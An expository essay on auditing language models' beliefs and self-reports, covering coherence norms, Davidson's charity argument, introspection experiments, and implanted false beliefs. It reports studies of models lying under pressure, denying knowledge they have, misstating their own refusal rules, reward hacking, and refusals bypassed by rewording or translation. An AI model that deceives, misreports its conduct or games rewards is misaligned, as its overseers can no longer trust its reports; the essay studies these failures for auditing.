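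Coherence norms are the rules that beliefs should be consistent and that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether these rules apply to models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs breaks one of these rules, but a toaster can't be irrational because the rules don't apply to it.

Hofweber and colleagues grant the controversial claim that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, so its states are supposed to help it do that. If representing the world falsely improved its predictions, those states would still be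 working as they should. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only this training generally has no beliefs.

Another objection is that the internet, which supplies the training data, contradicts itself. A model that learned this data faithfully should therefore contradict itself too, and it seems wrong to demand consistency from the model. People differ from such a model because their evidence, though often conflicting, comes from a world that contains no contradictions.

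They answer that developers usually train models further on human ratings of their answers. If the raters reward truthfulness, part of the purpose of the model's states becomes being true. The demand for consistency then applies, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. The demand that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability also applies, because for any set that breaks those laws, some set that obeys them is more accurate whatever the facts are. A developer might also give a model's states this purpose by connecting the model to a camera or by selecting its training text for truth.

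This answer depends heavily on what the raters reward. As Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Developers also want answers to be helpful and concise. If the developer of the invented model rewarded it for saying "January" regardless of when its data ended, that part of its training did not reward accuracy about the date.

A model with both kinds of training is also subject to conflicting demands. If it contradicts itself, it may be irrational, or it may have accurately learned contradictory text. To distinguish these explanations, several of the same researchers trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. Hofweber and colleagues think this mostly supports the idea that coherence norms influence models, but a model that only copied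 its data would show the same pattern.

An auditor can look for errors without settling whether a model's answers express beliefs. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is false, whether or not the model was obliged to avoid that. The question matters more when the answers are consistent, because a coherentist can give weight to that consistency only if the answers express beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues also define a model's credence, or degree of belief, in a statement p. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and look at the probabilities the model gives to its possible replies:

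credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent)).

Suppose that a model, when asked about p, gives a 30% probability to replies such as "yes" and "indeed", 10% to replies such as "no", and 60% to replies that avoid the question. Its credence in p is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If it gives 20% each to assent and dissent when asked about not-p, its credence in not-p is 0.5. They add up to 1.25 instead of 1, so they are incoherent. The definition rightly allows this, since a measure that forced the credences to add up to 1 couldn't detect incoherence of this kind.

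But the definition covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call "revealed belief", the belief a model shows in its answers. They say it won't work for models that can lie. An auditor who uses it therefore assumes the model is sincere.

### Four conditions for finding a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model instead. Economists can get people to reveal their real opinions by paying them for accurate forecasts. Nobody can usefully pay a language model, but researchers can read and alter its activations. Suppose a probe finds a pattern in those activations that seems to mark sentences as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, and think the pattern is more like belief the better it meets them:

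- **Accuracy.** The pattern marks most sentences correctly on subjects where the model ought to know the answers.
- **Coherence.** The marks are consistent, survive rewording, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the pattern works across subjects, for instance for both cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on the pattern when it produces text.

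Coherence is only one of the four criteria because too many other patterns satisfy it. Contrast-consistent search had the same problem. For example, a pattern that marked what is true in an imaginary world could be perfectly coherent. Requiring accuracy rules out such patterns, but only if the researcher knows some facts about the real world.

Accuracy isn't enough either, because a probe can be accurate on one set of sentences and fail on their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained on sentences such as "Penguins can fly". When negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" were added, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones. A coherence check can expose this, because a sentence and its negation should get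 opposite labels.

To test for use, researchers can change the activations that seem to mark a statement as true so that they mark it as false. If the model then gets worse at telling true statements from false ones, it was probably relying on those activations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran such tests. They also found some evidence against uniformity, since the pattern for truth seemed to differ between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

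An auditor who has only a model's statements can test only for coherence. Testing for accuracy requires known answers, testing for uniformity requires known answers in several subjects, and testing for use requires access to the model's internals.

Some sceptics think language models have no beliefs to express. Murray Shanahan argued that a basic language model has no real knowledge because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Natural selection, for example, favoured people who left descendants, whether or not their beliefs were true, but tracking the truth about some things helped people survive and reproduce.

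The comparison also counts against Hofweber and colleagues' view of pretraining. If learning to predict text can't produce states that are supposed to be true, they need to explain how natural selection produced such states in us.

### Characters with consistent beliefs

Shanahan and colleagues have also described models as role-playing. On this view, a model plays a character, and its statements express the character's beliefs. An actor who plays a Danish prince makes coherent statements about Denmark, but we learn little from them about what the actor believes.

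In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure such characters. They treat a trait as a score on some pattern of behaviour, and say a model has the trait consistently if its score varies little between samples of questions. One trait is having logically coherent beliefs. To test it, they ask a model, for example, whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. If it answers yes to the first two, it should answer yes to the third. They found no clear trend across models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, though the most coherent model, Claude Instant 1.2, was also the most accurate.

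Ward and colleagues claim only that models can behave like characters with consistent beliefs. They also found that a trait such as truthfulness may stay constant through a conversation in some settings, but in others it mirrors what the model has already said. This is a problem for an audit within a single conversation. Once the invented model has said that its data end in January, its later answers may agree with that claim because the model has already made it.

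On the role-play view, a model's statements can still be useful. An actor playing a doctor may give sound medical advice if a doctor wrote the script. But the audience would have to know something about the script to rely on the advice, because a consistent performance wouldn't be enough.

### What models say under pressure

Ren and colleagues tested sincerity with their MASK benchmark, which contains about 1,500 situations designed to pressure a model to lie. Each concerns a fact that people can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, describes six kinds of pressure. For example, some prompts have the model continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and others give it facts privately while encouraging it to tell the user something else.

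Ren and colleagues infer a model's belief from its answers to neutral questions. They usually ask three, plus two indirect ones for yes-or-no facts. They count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts this belief. The table shows some of their results from March 2025.

| Model | Situations in which it lied |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
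| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |

No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of the situations. In the remaining cases, the models evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

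The measurements are somewhat rough. Ren and colleagues used another language model to sort the answers, and its verdicts matched theirs in 86.4% of the 150 examples they checked by hand. They also built the intention to mislead into the situations and didn't test for it separately. They left out obvious fiction, but a proponent of the role-play view could still say that a model writing a misleading press statement is playing a press officer. They reply that the models' own reports confirmed the lies, though those reports would need checking too.

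The larger problem for an auditor is that the benchmark treats every answer to a neutral question as sincere. Suppose the invented model is withholding the result of the March election from everyone. It would also deny knowing the result when asked neutrally, and Ren and colleagues' method would record that denial as its belief. To test the method on this kind of lie, researchers would need a model whose beliefs they already knew, perhaps because they had implanted them.

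A model's statements can also differ from what it otherwise treats as true when nobody has pressured it. In the finance test, GPT-5 often picked the right value for a fact it said it didn't know. It may not have been lying, but its choices showed that it had information it said it lacked. Checking its denials for consistency would not have revealed this.

### Davidson's charitable interpreter

Donald Davidson held that only a belief could be a reason for a belief. In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge*, he thought that a believer's coherent beliefs must be mostly true, and he tried to show this by asking what it takes to have beliefs at all. He didn't extend this claim to sentences in general. He agreed that consistent sentences needn't be true, since a sentence and its negation can each belong to a consistent set.

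His argument starts with an interpreter who meets someone speaking a completely unfamiliar language. She can't tell what he means without knowing what he believes, and can't tell what he believes without knowing what he means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains how she can make a start. She assumes that he is mostly right about his surroundings and fairly consistent, which is known as the principle of charity. If he keeps making the same sounds when a rabbit appears, she supposes that he is talking about rabbits, and she revises this as she learns more. The rest of the argument is roughly this:

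1. In the simplest cases, an interpreter has to take a belief to be about whatever regularly causes it.
2. This isn't only a rule for interpreters. The regular cause is what makes the belief about that thing.
3. So most of a person's simplest beliefs are true. A belief that rabbits regularly cause is a belief about rabbits.
4. More complicated beliefs get their content partly from their connections to simpler ones.
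5. So a person's general picture of the world must be largely right, and there is a presumption that any belief that coheres with it is true.

Sosa's *Davidson's Epistemology* (2003) discusses Barry Stroud's objection that charity supports a weaker conclusion. An interpreter who correctly understands a speaker can't find most of his beliefs false, judging by her own beliefs, but they could both be wrong. Davidson once tried to rule this out by imagining an interpreter who knew everything. She too would have to interpret the speaker as mostly agreeing with her, and since all her beliefs were true, most of his would be true as well. He later withdrew this argument, though *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter* (2009) defends a modified version.

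Sosa agrees that the rules of interpretation don't establish the stronger conclusion on their own. The argument therefore depends on the claim in step 2 that causes fix what beliefs are about, and this claim has an odd consequence. Suppose a computer has supplied all of someone's experiences since birth. The regular causes of their beliefs about "rabbits" are states of the computer, so by Davidson's reasoning the beliefs are about those states and would be mostly true even if there were no animals.

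### Whether charity extends to language models

For a language model, text takes the place of the computer. Text about rabbits regularly causes a model to make statements about rabbits. If the model's beliefs are about their nearest causes, they could be mostly true of the text even if the text were wrong about rabbits.

Davidson recognised that a belief has both near and distant causes. In *The Emergence of Thought*, he used what he called triangulation to explain which cause the belief is about. Two creatures react to the same thing and to each other's reactions, and their thoughts are about the cause they share. A person and a model that only exchange text have no shared object in front of them to react to. A model connected to a camera might come closer to triangulation.

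A language model's history does give some support to the view that its statements express beliefs. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact replica of him. He denied that the replica would have thoughts, because it had no history connecting its words to things in the world. A language model has such a history, though an indirect one. Some of the people who wrote its training text had seen rabbits, for example, and what they wrote helps to explain what the model says about rabbits.

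Davidson would probably not have been persuaded that a model's statements express beliefs. He thought beliefs were states of people with intentions, desires and sense organs. He also thought that a mouse trained to say "cheese" would mean nothing by it, because words have meaning only in a rich context of other words and thoughts. A model can at least connect "cheese" with milk, mice and many other things.

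Even if the argument extends to models, it gives an auditor without ground truth very little help. Davidson's interpreter can see the rabbit the speaker is talking about, so she knows something about it that she didn't learn from him. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition, which they compare to charity, also starts with questions whose answers the researcher knows. And an auditor who works out a model's beliefs by assuming they are mostly true can't then claim to have discovered that they are.

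Davidson also claimed only that our general picture of the world must be right, and allowed that any particular belief might be false. The invented model could be right about rabbits, Peru and most other things and still be wrong about when its training data end. If its developer simply trained it to say "January", that answer may have more in common with the mouse's "cheese" than with the model's other statements.

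## Checking what a model says about itself

Suppose a model says it never helps anyone write malware. An auditor can rephrase the question, ask the model for malware, or look inside the model for whatever produces the answer. Each check can expose a different kind of error.

| Compare the self-report with | What a mismatch shows | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Another self-report | At least one of the two is wrong | Both could be wrong |
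| The model's behaviour | The model misdescribes what it does | The report could be right by luck, or because training taught the model to say it |
| The model's internal states | The report doesn't depend on the state it describes, even if it is correct | Reports about other states could still be baseless |

Behaviour is especially useful because it can provide the ground truth for a model's reports about its own conduct, though not for other kinds of report. If a model says it won't write malware, an auditor can ask for some and see whether the model writes it. The auditor could also test the invented model's claim to know nothing about the March election by making it pick the winner from a list, but would have to know who won to mark the answer.

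### Reliable answers and valid ones

Psychologists who write questionnaires distinguish reliability from validity. A questionnaire is reliable if it gives stable results, for example when people take it twice or answer reworded questions. It is valid if it measures what its writers intended. A man who, out of vanity, always adds three centimetres to his height gives reliable answers, but they are not fully valid as a measure of his height.

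Comparing self-reports with each other tests only reliability. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) presents a 48-item questionnaire for language models. Half of the items form scale A, which covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions such as gaining power. The other half form scale B, which covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning.

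Across 41 models, the questionnaire was about as reliable as those psychologists use with people. Scores on differently worded versions of the same scale correlated at 0.84, and scores taken eight months apart correlated at 0.93. Internal consistency, which measures how closely the answers within a scale are related, ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.

To find out where such answers come from, Plisiecki and colleagues compared 67 models before and after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. B rose in 62 of the 67, and the average change was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, A changed little, but it fell from 0.47 to 0.08 in one Qwen model.

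Models with low A scores could still describe distress. Among the 41 models, the quarter with the lowest scores rated their agreement with statements about distress at 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when pretending to be a typical person. In the highest quarter, the figures were 0.54 and 0.58.

Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the answers mainly show how training has shaped the way models respond. They recommend the questionnaire for auditing how models present themselves, not for finding out whether models have experiences. The before-and-after comparison is imperfect, because models without post-training can't follow a chat format and the researchers had to restrict them to answering with a number. But the results suggest that training can give a model a stable, coherent self-description, whether or not it is accurate. The researchers also cite another researcher's questionnaire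 that was highly reliable but largely failed to predict how models behaved in open-ended tasks.

### Stated rules and actual refusals

Mittal's audit compared models' stated safety rules with what they did. It covered four models and 45 kinds of request, such as requests for hate speech or risky financial advice, and had four steps:

1. Ask the model five questions about each kind of request: what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether the framing matters, and how it would state its policy in one sentence.
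2. Have a judge model classify the stated policy. An absolute rule allows no exceptions, a conditional rule names some, and an adaptive rule also depends on framing, such as whether the request is for fiction. A policy too vague to test counts as opaque.
3. In new conversations, send the model harmful requests, and others that only sound harmful, and record whether it refuses.
4. Work out from the stated rule what the model should have done, and calculate how often it did that.

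In the audit's notation, an absolute rule for a category C is ∀x ∈ C: refuse(x), meaning the model refuses every request x in C. Under a conditional rule, the model complies if x meets the stated condition and refuses otherwise. Writing rules in this form lets a program compare them with the model's behaviour.

| Model | Absolute rules (of 45) | Opaque rules | Behaviour matched the rule | Match for absolute rules |
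|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 80.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 54.5% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 29.4% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0 | 24.5% | 21.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, said it refused all requests to promote a religion. It then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism, and it broke the rule in all ten of the category's basic tests. The self-report was false, even though writing the post may well have been the better behaviour. Comparing the model's statements with each other would probably not have revealed this, because a rule with no exceptions is coherent.

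All four models stated the same type of rule for only five of the 45 categories. When Mittal reworded or translated the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's refusal rate fell from 67% to 23%.

A model can score well on consistency simply by refusing a lot. On the harmful requests, the method predicts a refusal whether the model's rule is absolute, conditional or adaptive, and all 14,072 recorded violations came from those requests. The highest-scoring model, o4-mini, also refused most often. The score leaves out 13 categories in which o4-mini declined to describe its policy. Penalising it for these would reduce its score to 56.8%, close to GPT-4.1's.

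The judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was one of the four under test, although Mittal describes it as external to them. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 86.7% of DeepSeek's classifications. Mittal acknowledges that asking for precise commitments may have pushed models to state stricter rules than they otherwise would. A better test of self-knowledge would check whether the details of a rule predict behaviour. If a model says it makes exceptions for educational requests, for example, adding an educational purpose to a request should change its answer.

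### Judging its own work

Models often check their own output, for example by reviewing code they have just written. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models apply a concept the same way when they produce something and when they evaluate it. In one test, a model alters a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the altered question. If it picks another option, it either altered the question badly or answered it badly, but the test doesn't show which.

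The researchers ran twelve such tests on ten models, using 491 concepts, and corrected the scores for chance. The results varied widely. When asked to give a right answer for a wrong reason and then judge the result, GPT-4o always gave a verdict that matched the instruction, while GPT-5 did no better than chance.

They then compared consistency with a catalogue of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the analysis adjusted for their medical exam scores. This link appeared across models (p = 0.036), but not across concepts within one model.

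The finding is suggestive at best, because it rests on only ten models. Mancoridis and Hitzig also note that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes. That tendency could explain much of the result, since a model that approves whatever it has written will pass many of these tests and also miss its own mistakes. The association weakened considerably when they left out the test in which a model writes an incomplete explanation and then judges it.

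### Predicting its own behaviour

You can tell whether you are hungry without looking in a mirror, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. If models had it, their self-reports could contain information that an outside observer couldn't get as easily.

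Binder, Chua and colleagues ran an early test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model, M1, to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model, M2, on records of M1's behaviour to make the same predictions. M1 was more accurate than M2, even when M2 was the stronger model overall. The researchers found this advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

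M1 may have worked out what it would say and then described that. A person who is asked whether they would order the fish can do the same by imagining the menu. They still have an advantage over other people in predicting their choice, but they don't need to look at their inner states to do it.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a similar advantage without special training. Models generally predicted their own behavior, such as the fifth word of their next answer, better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning first, how it would decide an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. Its predictions were closer to the decisions it made after reasoning than its immediate answers were. But asking for a prediction may just have made the model answer more carefully. Naphade and colleagues suggest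 a similar explanation for the effect in another model.

Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter standard. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. They tested this with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model that names its own temperature correctly may just be guessing from the text. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model told to write a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature. An outsider could guess the same way, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures.

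The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that also gave a negative result. The experiment compared models' stated judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities they gave those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

### Injected thoughts

Lindsey's experiments test self-reports more directly by altering models' internal activity. In one, he told Claude Opus 4.1 that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one. In some trials, he added the activation pattern for a concept, such as writing in capitals, as he asked. The model sometimes reported detecting an injected thought and correctly named the concept. It reported the injection before its own output could have given it a clue.

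Other researchers doubt that this shows much self-knowledge. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models notice that something is wrong but can't reliably identify the concept involved, and tend to guess common words such as "apple".

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspected in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models were detecting anything unusual, not just changes to their internal states. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but included statements such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B, like Claude, could often distinguish a real injection from a normal trial. But when the only options were "injection" and "nothing", Llama also labelled some of the strange prompts as injections. When the options also included text manipulation, neither model reliably distinguished the two kinds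 of interference.

This criticism may be too strict. A prompt about being obsessed with bread also changes a model's activations, so the model could be detecting an internal change in both cases without knowing its cause. A person might likewise notice that they keep thinking about bread without knowing whether hypnosis or an advert caused it. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used. Still, their results show that a correct report of an injection needn't come from a specific ability to inspect internal states.

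Singh and colleagues found a clearer problem with another experiment, in which models learned from examples to predict labels based on their own activations. In one version, the labels tracked whether a sentence described something unethical, so a model could predict them just by understanding the sentence. When they shuffled the labels before deriving the activation pattern from them, the model's predictions were little better than always giving the most common label.

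They also argue that no behavioural test could establish introspection in the strong sense, which requires a separate process that monitors the model's other processing. A model uses its internal states when it judges whether a film review is positive, but that would not usually be called introspection. This distinction matters for theories of mind, but less for an auditor, who mainly needs to know whether a report reliably tracks the state it describes.

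*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial reply. According to Singh and colleagues, it identified a circuit in Gemma that detects anomalies. Adding a fixed pattern to the activations improved the model's reports of injections by about 75% on new concepts and left most of the underlying computation unchanged. So a model that doesn't report an injection may have detected it but be reluctant to say so. Singh and colleagues object that the circuit could still be detecting anomalies in general.

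*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) uses a test whose results can't be explained by strange wording. The researchers alter a model's activations at one of nine ordinary sentences as it reads them, then ask it which sentence it was. OLMo 3 32B, a model without post-training, was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance.

The alteration was four times the size of a typical activation and left an obvious trace. Early in the model's training, when its own answers were still at chance, a probe reading its activations could find the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. Even before training, when the model's weights were random, the probe's accuracy was 37.2%. The trained model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the change six layers further into the network. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model could pass this test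 without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

### Why the report must depend on the state

Belinda Li, a researcher at MIT, combines several of these requirements in *Introspective Interpretability* (2026). She calls a model introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency". A model is self-consistent in this sense if its descriptions of itself fit its behaviour or internal workings, which is more demanding than consistency among its statements. Its access is privileged if it explains itself better than another model could with the same resources.

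The word "causal" means that the description should change when the behaviour changes. Li imagines a model that diagnoses illnesses and is too easily swayed by patients' suggestions. If its developer trains it to ignore those suggestions, its account of how it reaches a diagnosis should change too.

A match between what a model says about itself and how it behaves can't establish that the statement depends on the behaviour. Suppose the developer had trained the model to ignore suggestions and, separately, to say that it ignores them. The statement would match the behaviour, but if later training made the model easily swayed again, it might go on saying the same thing. An auditor could discover this only by changing the behaviour, or by finding a case where it had changed, and then asking the model again.

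Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem inside models in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained a small Llama model to report how active one of its neurons (small units whose activity a model computes as it reads) was at a particular word. After ordinary training on the correct values, the model's reports correlated strongly with the neuron's activity. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports for many neurons in the later layers were no longer related to the actual value.

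The model had learned to infer the value from other signals that usually went with it instead of reading the value itself, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. Nobody would notice this until the value no longer matched those signals. Training the model on overwritten values as well fixed most of the problem and made its reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. But this ability didn't extend to neurons or layers that the training hadn't covered.

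Li also wants a model's reports to affect the states they describe, so that training a model to say that it ignores suggestions would make it ignore them. That would help developers control models, but an audit only requires that the state cause the report.

### Whether any self-report has become a basic belief

The best candidate may be the reports in Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. When choosing a washing machine for Gregor Samsa, for example, it had to give particular weights to the noise, the price and three other features. The researchers had picked the weights at random, and the model saw only which choices were right. In separate conversations, they then asked it how heavily it had weighted each feature.

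| Stage of training | Correlation of choices with the intended weights | Correlation of self-reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model became fairly accurate about its own preferences, though nobody had trained it to report them. The weights behind those preferences were random, so it couldn't have guessed them by common sense, and it couldn't have inferred them from earlier choices in the same conversation.

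To find out whether the reports depended on the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their choices. The researchers measured which of the added weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. This suggests that the accurate models' reports drew on the same stored preferences as their choices.

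On a reliabilist view, those reports could express basic beliefs, since the process that produces them is fairly accurate and seems to start from the preferences, not from other beliefs. An acquaintance theorist would also require the model to be aware of its preferences, which the experiment doesn't test.

Even on the reliabilist view, the result covers very little. It concerns simple preferences that the researchers had created, and smaller models in the same family made good choices but described them badly. The overlap scores also varied too much to show whether any single model's reports are grounded. An accurate model with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which describes itself correctly for reasons unconnected with its preferences.

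The researchers had to compare the model's reports with its choices to find out which reports were accurate. Judging how far to trust GPT-5's claims to know financial facts also required an answer key. If some of a model's self-reports are basic beliefs, an auditor still needs checks like these to identify them.

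## How a coherent set of statements can be false

In the invented audit, the model's three statements about its training are coherent but false by stipulation. Real models can come to make coherent but false statements in at least four ways. They can learn from false documents, make the same mistakes as other models, learn to be consistent whether or not they are right, or adapt their answers to whoever is testing them.

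### Implanted beliefs

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false, for instance that nobody is testing it. One method is to fine-tune the model (train it further) on thousands of invented documents that treat the falsehood as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 falsehoods, mostly in copies of Llama 3.3 70B with one falsehood per copy.

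The researchers first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the falsehood was true, including its background and consequences. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, for example, the description might have to explain why a year is still the same length. In effect, they wrote a coherent alternative system and trained a model on it, which is the closest experimental counterpart to the alternative systems objection.

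To test whether the implanted claims affected reasoning more generally, the researchers set tasks where the falsehood mattered only indirectly. They asked one copy, which had been taught that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. In such tasks, the models mostly reasoned from the implanted claim, although the most absurd claims had less influence.

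To test how firmly the models held the falsehood, the researchers told them that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also had a second model spend four turns pointing out contradictions that the falsehood caused, much like a coherence audit. The models usually kept to the falsehood and often argued back, citing details from the invented documents. Letting a reasoning model think for longer made almost no difference.

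Finally, Slocum and colleagues examined the models' internal activations with probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. The probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that such probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, in which case their results would be another coherence check. Slocum and colleagues therefore also trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, using a smaller model.

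| Kind of falsehood | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | Missed all of them |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Caught |
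| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Caught |

The blatant falsehoods did worst, presumably because they conflict with so much else that a model has learned. The copy trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A consistency check could have caught that. Coherence with a large body of accurate knowledge therefore gives some protection against falsehood, as a coherentist would expect. It gives the least protection against false claims that conflict with little else the model has learned, such as a wrong training cutoff, because a model's knowledge of physics has no bearing on whether its data ended in January or in May.

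The results for events after the cutoff slightly overstate how well the method works. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so the false versions, in which those events hadn't happened, seemed plausible to the models even before training. The stricter probes are also hard to interpret. They may have detected quirks of the invented documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise, rather than the model's disbelief.

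Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a marked slot in its prompt. They counted how often it acted on a claim without mentioning the claim's source. On simple questions about claims it had never trained on, the original model did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 other false claims and to 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model also invented authorities to support the claims and dismissed the truth as outdated. But it abandoned the claims under pressure more often than models fine-tuned on a single falsehood did. It did worst on claims about events after its training cutoff, because it tended to cite the prompt as its source.

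In the same experiments, models fine-tuned on one falsehood also became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. An auditor might notice this side effect, but only if they know which things are real.

A model can pass all these tests and still lack something we would expect of a belief. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do it can become more harmful in unrelated situations, apparently because they associate it with bad behaviour. If the trained model had really believed that reward hacking was acceptable, learning to do it shouldn't have made the model more harmful elsewhere.

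The model seemed to adopt the belief. It expressed the belief when asked, applied it in related contexts, defended it in debate, and judged its own reward hacking more favourably. When Jose and Stastny then trained the model on coding problems that rewarded hacking, it still became more harmful, with average misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55 across four training runs. Models that had never seen the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 after the same training. Stating in the prompt that hacking was acceptable during training did prevent the harm.

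In a further experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did lead the models to adopt those views once they had learned to hack. Jose and Stastny think the documents can create new associations but have unpredictable effects on existing ones. Their case concerns whether a kind of behaviour is acceptable, so the result may not apply to claims about ovens or training dates. But it does show that a model's statements and behaviour can be consistent with each other even though the model later learns as if it didn't hold the belief.

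### Errors that models share

An auditor could expose an implanted falsehood, or another mistake peculiar to one model, by asking other developers' models, which haven't read the invented documents. But this check can miss the many mistakes that models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

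The benchmark's developers conclude that the 15 models collectively know the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But if each question has four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models fail on the same questions and when they choose the same wrong answers. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of the questions.

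| Both models wrong | Their wrong answers match | Accuracy where the models agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of questions | 33% of the time | 98% |
| 4% | 87% | 95% |
| 15% | 33% | 94% |
| 15% | 87% | 85% |

In the worst case, agreement raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to only 85%. Adding more models with the same weaknesses would not help much, for the same reason that a small chance of copying greatly weakened the evidence from ten witnesses.

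Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, so the study describes the three models as, in effect, "a single oracle with noise".

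That description may be too strong. Some correlation between errors is unavoidable even among excellent forecasters, because if two of them sensibly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both estimates will have been too low. The human range also comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. Even so, an auditor who asks all three models gets much less than three independent opinions.

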